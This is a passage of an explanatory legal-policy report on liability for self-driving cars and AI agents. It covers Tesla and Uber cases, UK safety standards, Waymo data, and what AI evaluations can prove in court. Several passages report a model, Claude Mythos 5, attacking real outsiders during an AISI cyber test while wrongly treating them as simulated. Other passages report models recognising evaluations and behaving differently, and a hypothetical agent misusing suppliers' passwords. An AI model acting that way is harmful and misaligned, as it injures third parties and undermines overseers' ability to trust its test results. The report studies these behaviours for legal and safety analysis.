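In 2026 Tesla settled at least two other lawsuits over deaths. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes how Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. She was hit and killed by a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which was more capable than Autopilot but also needed supervision. Her death led federal regulators to investigate whether the system could fail to detect that glare, dust or fog had impaired its cameras. If it could, a driver might have too little time to take over, and blaming the driver would be much less convincing than it was in McGee's case.

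The other case concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck in California. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. His family sued, alleging that Tesla's advertising had led him to think the car would drive itself. The judge, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and cleared the way for a trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. Mendoza Martinez was the customer who had allegedly believed the advertising, so the case lacked the gap that defeated the misrepresentation claim in Florida. A trial might have shown how much a misleading name adds to a manufacturer's liability when the manual contradicts it, but Tesla settled. The terms of both settlements are confidential.

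### Prosecuting the person in the driver's seat

In the two best-known American prosecutions, the defendant was the human supervisor. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of an Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, and Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road and take over if necessary, but Vasquez was looking down just before the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation.

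The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber as well. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had switched off the car manufacturer's built-in emergency braking. The board also found that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. Even so, an Arizona county prosecutor announced in 2019, with little explanation, that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

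Uber would have been hard to prosecute, as any large company is. Several people had made choices that contributed to the death, and a prosecutor would have had to show that the company's own conduct was criminally negligent or reckless. Vasquez had only one job and visibly wasn't doing it, which made charging Vasquez much easier. But that doesn't show that Vasquez was more to blame than the people who designed a test with one bored person as the last safeguard.

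Prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary Tesla owner, with vehicular manslaughter over a December 2019 crash in Gardena, California. His car left a freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light at high speed and hit a Honda, killing two people. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

Both defendants gave up their right to a trial, so no jury decided how far a person may rely on automation before the reliance becomes criminal. A criminal court also couldn't have divided guilt the way the Florida jury divided responsibility. A manufacturer's carelessness might persuade a judge to impose a lighter sentence, but it wouldn't reduce a manslaughter conviction in proportion to the manufacturer's share of the blame.

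### When nobody is driving

In January 2018, motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors over a collision in San Francisco with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt. The Bolt had begun to change lanes and then moved back towards him. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, he alleged that the car itself had driven carelessly, rather than that its design was defective, and sought damages from General Motors.

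This was close to the test Abbott proposes for a computer that does a person's job. Nilsson would have had to show that a careful driver wouldn't have moved back into the lane, but he wouldn't have had to examine the software. He would also have needed a rule making General Motors liable for the car's negligence, as an employer is for an employee's. The parties settled in 2018, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent.

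A more serious accident in San Francisco in October 2023 also led to no ruling on that question. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her. It later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

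The prosecutors didn't need to decide whether the car had driven carelessly, because people had written the report. A careful human driver who had just hit someone would have checked where that person was before moving. Under a test like the one in Nilsson's complaint, that part of the accident would probably have been easy to judge, even though the first collision was another driver's fault.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

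Britain has tried to settle these questions before driverless cars arrive in large numbers. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for approving and supervising self-driving cars. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but may have to take over when the car signals them to. The Act also makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that a car can drive itself when it can't, or to give regulators false safety information. A regulator could therefore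 challenge a name like "Autopilot" before anyone is hurt.

To be authorised, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must judge this with the help of a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement for comment in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026).

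The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had earlier considered three possible standards:

1. as safe as a person who drives carefully and competently;
2. as safe as a person who is never to blame for an accident;
3. safer overall than the average human driver.

The third is the easiest to meet because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat that average and still be more dangerous than people who drive properly. The second is the most demanding because it allows the car to be in crashes that other people cause, but almost never to cause one itself.

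Respondents to the Law Commissions disagreed about which option to choose, so the Commissions left the decision to ministers. The draft adopts the first option as a minimum. Some respondents to a later consultation thought this too low for machines that never get tired. The department answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one could delay cars that would save lives. This argument is reasonable for the first self-driving cars, but it gets weaker as the cars improve. If most become much safer than a careful driver, one that only just matches that driver will look poorly designed.

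A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard. Automated cars would have to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would also have to run a safety management system, monitor their cars in use and present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it, and wanted British rules to match so that manufacturers wouldn't have to prove the same things twice.

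### Why the draft describes behaviour instead of setting a number

Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a car should drive. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take particular care around people at greater risk. Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have.

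The department gives several reasons for rejecting a target. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving cars, so there is too little data to show whether a car meets one. Collision rates vary between types of road, and police records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures also arrive too late, because officials have to decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven many miles. A court applying Diamantis's benchmark, which compares injury rates, would have the same trouble with a new system.

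Behaviour is easier to test in advance. One list of skills that officials can check in a self-driving car is based on the methods of British driving examiners. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The weak point is the department's belief that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers in its tests will be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can pass a person after a short drive because people who handle ordinary junctions well rarely mistake the moon for a traffic light, but software can drive perfectly for an hour and still make that mistake. The Act partly deals with this by requiring ministers to report every year on how the cars have performed, so statistics will still matter after authorisation.

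Two of the principles address problems that may not show up in an overall injury rate. One is that self-driving cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The other is that any comparison with human drivers should be with sober, attentive and law-abiding ones in similar places and circumstances. A manufacturer therefore couldn't rely on a low overall rate if its cars were unusually dangerous to wheelchair users, or compare a car that uses only motorways with people driving in cities.

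When the Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025, some respondents objected that the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, without enough independent scrutiny. They compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. The Florida dispute over crash data lends some support to their objection. A regulator can demand records as a condition of keeping a car on the road, but it needs people who can tell whether the records are complete.

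### Waymo's safety record

The department cites Waymo's record as evidence that driverless cars can already do better than average drivers. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's researchers compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
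|---|---|
| Causing serious injury | 85% fewer |
| Injuring a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injuring a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injuring a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers in general. Waymo supplied the data on its own cars for both studies. Peer reviewers can check the method but can't easily tell whether a company has left out a crash. This is somewhat less of a concern for the insurance study, because people who want compensation have a reason to file a claim whatever Waymo records.

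The figures compare the fleet with average drivers, not careful ones, but the difference is large enough that the fleet could still be safer than careful drivers. If careful and competent drivers cause serious injuries at half the average rate, a fleet that causes 85% fewer than average would still cause 70% fewer than they do. The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles, and they don't directly measure safety on British roads or the safety of other companies' cars.

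Safety records also can't decide a lawsuit over a single crash, unless a court adopts a test like Diamantis's. If a Waymo car ran a stop sign and hit someone standing beside a parked car, Waymo's safety record would be good evidence that the company was right to put the car on the road, but not that the car drove carefully on that occasion. In Britain the car's insurer would pay, and could then argue with Waymo about whose fault the crash was.

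## What must an AI evaluation show to count as legal evidence?

Tesla defended its car in Florida partly by arguing that it met industry standards, and Waymo would defend itself after a crash by citing its safety record. The purchasing agent's developer would offer evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do or how often it fails. Courts have little experience with evaluations, but they have long dealt with evidence about industry practice and technical standards.

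### Custom and technical standards

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck and two of the barges sank. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after a fairly mild forecast that morning. The evening forecast was worse, but neither tug received it. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios, and the ones their masters had brought weren't working.

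In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable even though their owner, like nearly every other, did not supply radios. Only one line did. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. He also found no settled custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and some didn't. The decision is therefore strongest against a company that ignores a cheap precaution some of its competitors already take.

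*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported cases and finds that courts take a similar attitude to technical standards. A defendant almost never wins because it complied with a standard, and rarely loses only because it breached one. Judges ask what a party wants the standard to prove, whether it covers this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. The parties often dispute whether the jury should hear about the standard at all. In the Florida case, the victims tried to exclude the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. The judge let Tesla use it, but the jury still found the company partly responsible.

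The survey covers fairly few cases, and its citations need checking. Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they researched and drafted it with ChatGPT's help, and a footnote credits Hand with the phrase "collective and cumulative learning", which doesn't appear in his opinion. The survey's main finding is still consistent with his decision.

Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as a failure to take reasonable care, provided that the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. A standard example is driving at night without the headlights that the law requires. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where an unlicensed doctor had injured a patient, New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't show that the treatment was careless. By similar reasoning, forgetting to file a safety form wouldn't show that an AI developer was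 careless if filing it would have prevented nothing.

Obeying a statute is not a complete defence either, because safety laws usually set a minimum. The main exception is a federal law that displaces state claims, as the Supreme Court held for some approved medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Courts are reluctant to read a law that way unless Congress was clear about it.

AI standards deserve less weight as evidence than most other safety standards. A car standard usually reflects decades of accidents, but committees are writing AI standards before there is much experience to learn from. Many of these standards describe how a company should manage risk, not how a safe system behaves. A developer that followed one of them has shown that it had a process for managing risk, but it still needs evidence of how the agent itself behaves.

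### Matching the evidence to the question

An evaluation can answer one legal question well and be useless for another.

| Legal question | Evidence it needs | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | A dated record of the hazards the developer looked for and what it found | A high score on ordinary tasks |
| Did the developer breach the standard of care? | The cost and effect of safeguards it did not adopt | The failure rate of the version it released |
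| Did the system meet a reasonable-system standard? | Its failure rate, beside that of people doing the same work in similar conditions | A failure rate with no comparison |
| Did a missing precaution cause the harm? | Logs of the event, and reruns in which only that precaution changes | Proof that the precaution is generally a good idea |
| Did the system intend the result? | Behaviour that keeps tracking the result across matched conditions | One transcript that sounds guilty |

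A record of hazards should include the searches that found nothing, since otherwise nobody can tell a safe system from one its developer never examined. Published results can also put other developers on notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and AISI had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Since AISI published its account on 4 August 2026, few developers of internet-connected agents could call that kind of behaviour unforeseeable. The rate of 9 in 43 is much less useful as evidence, because the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to models on general release.

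To show breach, a claimant needs test results for a sensible precaution the developer could have taken. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a supplier's password in 6 of 1,000 trial negotiations. That doesn't prove carelessness, because there may have been no sensible way to prevent it. If the developer hides all stored passwords, the logins stop, but the agent also fails to complete 150 purchases because it can't get into the furniture maker's own accounts. If the agent must instead ask the manager before using a password from outside the company, the logins fall to one and only 20 purchases are delayed. The claimant needs the results for asking the manager, but a developer that tests only the version it plans to sell won't have them, and the claimant's expert can't produce them without access to the model.

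A fair human baseline takes a lot of work to build. Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also has to count crashes the same way for both groups. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. In this example, comparing a fleet's crashed cars per mile with the public's crashes per mile would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

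Some of the choices favour the company. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. With that adjustment, its cars are in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo can't calculate a separate baseline for the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft safety principles, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

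Hardly any such human baselines exist for office work. To get one for the purchasing agent, someone would have to give human buyers the same negotiations, instructions and inbox containing a supplier's password, without telling them what the test was about.

On causation, Hand had good evidence even though nobody could rerun the storm. The masters who sheltered had faced the same weather on the same coast and had a forecast to guide them, and he valued their choice as the opinion of impartial experts. The master of the *Hooper* also testified that he would have turned back, but Hand gave this less weight because the question had called the forecast a "storm warning". An expert who reruns the hinge negotiation could make the same mistake, for example by calling the password stolen in the new prompt. The expert also needs the exact model version, its settings and everything the agent had read,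 so the logs matter.

Intent is the hardest to test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident, in which the model had tried to attack outsiders through the software they relied on, by recreating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

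A person who honestly thinks a target is a dummy doesn't intend to hurt anyone. The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it had enough information to recognize that the targets were real, but they don't show that it used that information when it attacked. A tester could run matched versions of the scenario, some with unmistakable proof that the targets were real and some with proof that they weren't. If the model attacked equally often in both, the attack didn't depend on its belief that the targets were simulated. That would undermine the excuse, but it wouldn't show that the model aimed to harm people.

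### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a developer reports that its agent completed 1,000 test tasks without failure. The agent's true failure rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that no failure happened to occur during the test.

Let p be the chance of failure on each task and n the number of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual convention, called 95% confidence, is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the one for which

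(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that customers use for 50,000 negotiations a month.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
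|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.5 |

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer still can't rule out 150 failures a month. That is the highest number consistent with the test results, and the true number may be far lower, so a claimant can't present 150 as the likely number.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating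 the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and the company still doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is much better. Waymo reports about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by its human baseline. A court could rely on that figure with some confidence, but it should be wary of any company that claims to have measured its cars' death rate before selling them.

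A confidence level describes how often a method gives a correct bound over many uses, not the probability that this particular car is safe. A judge can reach that probability only by weighing the test together with everything else known about the car. Lowering the level from 95% to 50% would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles without a death, but it would not make the test match the civil standard of proof, under which a claimant must show that something is more likely than not.

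### What weakens a result

The rule of three applies only if the tasks resemble real use and are independent of one another. A thousand negotiations in which the inbox contains no passwords don't test what the agent does when it finds one. And if the developer made its 1,000 tasks by changing the names and prices in 20 basic scenarios, variants of the same scenario may pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 1,000 tasks amount to only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

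A developer can also publish only its good results. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, a test of 1,000 tasks will find no failures about one time in twenty. A developer that runs the test fourteen times has a better than even chance of getting at least one run without failures to show a jury. The claimant should therefore ask for every run, including the ones the developer abandoned.

Updates make old results less relevant. Waymo combines crashes from all versions of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. That is reasonable for deciding whether the service as a whole has prevented injuries, but an injured person's claim concerns the version that was driving. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release. The purchasing agent's developer can rerun its old tests on each new version for much less than it costs to drive millions of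 miles. If it replaced the model in October without rerunning them, its March tests are weak evidence about a lie in November.

The newest difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

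Suppose the purchasing agent passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them, and suspicion always makes it behave well. Only the other 40 tests are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 7%. This is the most pessimistic reading, and it may be far too harsh if suspicion has little effect. A court would need to know the size of that effect, which developers rarely measure. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

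A model's behaviour could be worse in a test than in ordinary use. Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders while reasoning that they were simulated, so a defendant might dismiss a damaging test result on the ground that the model was only playing along. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That is clearly right in this case, because the model was mistaken and could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

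Tests can be made hard for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that covered a limited range of situations. None of the models tested could reliably tell its records from those of real use. That was in April 2026, and newer models may be better at spotting it. A developer that relies on a test like this should show that the model version in dispute couldn't recognise it.

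### Does testing create liability?

Some company lawyers worry that testing an AI creates liability by giving the developer knowledge of its faults. A developer that never tested for a fault can at least say that it didn't know about it. But if the purchasing agent's developer finds in March that the agent uses other people's passwords, the test report will be the claimant's best exhibit in November.

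This is true where the law requires actual awareness, as for recklessness. In negligence, ignorance is no defence if an ordinary test would have revealed the missing information.

Similarly, the barge owner in Hand's case had contracts with the cargo owners that excused it if it had used reasonable means to make the barges fit for the voyage. Hand found that the inspections, at least of the pumps, had been "perfunctory" and that adequate ones would have prevented the loss, so the contracts did not excuse the owner. That was a ruling on a contract, but the reasoning carries over easily to a duty of reasonable care.

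The newsletter fathomai describes a comparable pattern in lawsuits over stolen data. Claimants accuse companies of ignoring known weaknesses, but also of failing to install basic protection such as firewalls. A company can face the second accusation even if it knows nothing about its own security.

Whether a developer saves money by not testing its AI agent for faults depends on what claimants can prove. Suppose the agent has a fault that will cause $10 million of injuries, and that finding and repairing it would cost $2 million. A developer that finds the fault and ignores it might owe the $10 million and another $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that never tests owes $10 million if the victims can show that a reasonable developer would have found the fault. If they succeed half the time, not testing costs $5 million on average, which is more than the cost of testing and repair.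 If they succeed only one time in ten, not testing costs $1 million on average, which is less.

The worry is therefore justified when victims have little access to the system. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring a developer that skipped an available test to show that the test would have found nothing. They could also let victims' experts run the test.

fathomai raises a different objection, that a jury may have to decide years later which evaluations a developer should have chosen in a field that was still "very messy". Hindsight is a real danger, and even Hand wasn't careful about it. He wrote in 1932 that a good radio could "now" be bought cheaply, though the storm had been four years earlier. A developer can protect itself by recording, at the time, which tests were available, what they cost and why it chose the ones it ran. Surgeons did something similar with X-rays. Courts began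 admitting X-ray pictures within about two years of the first demonstration in 1895, and according to Hurwitz and Lu, surgeons were soon getting advice to take them in difficult cases partly for their own protection.

### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing that deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says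 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A voluntary promise isn't a statute, so breaking it wouldn't be negligence in itself, but the promise could still matter to companies that never signed it. If six leading developers hire auditors, a claimant suing a seventh can quote Hand's remark that those who thought a device necessary were right and the others "too slack". The seventh could answer that audits are worth their cost only for the most powerful models, which would be a good defense for a firm selling a simple purchasing agent. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the accord law, which would change the legal position.

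How much an audit proves depends on its terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led to small changes in the review but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

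A judge should discount such a review somewhat, even though Anthropic never used its veto. If developers can block unfavourable reviews, those that reach a court will be more favourable than average, just as a developer may publish one clean run out of fourteen. An auditor's report would be much stronger evidence if the auditor had chosen and run its own tests and was free to publish whatever it found.

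### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

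An injured person would struggle to use a violation to establish negligence per se. The plans cover catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Neither the delivery driver's crushed hand nor the hinge supplier's $90,000 loss is that kind of harm. Even after a catastrophe, a claimant would have to show that the violation contributed to the injury, which the patient in *Brown v. Shyne* could not do.

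The published documents may help claimants more than the penalties do. A developer that wrote in its plan that agents might misuse passwords can't easily say later that nobody could have foreseen it, and one that promised a particular test has admitted that the test was feasible. But the developer writes the plan, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise only what it is sure to do, which would leave claimants little to quote. They could still argue that a reasonable developer would have promised more, and *The T.J. Hooper* would support them.
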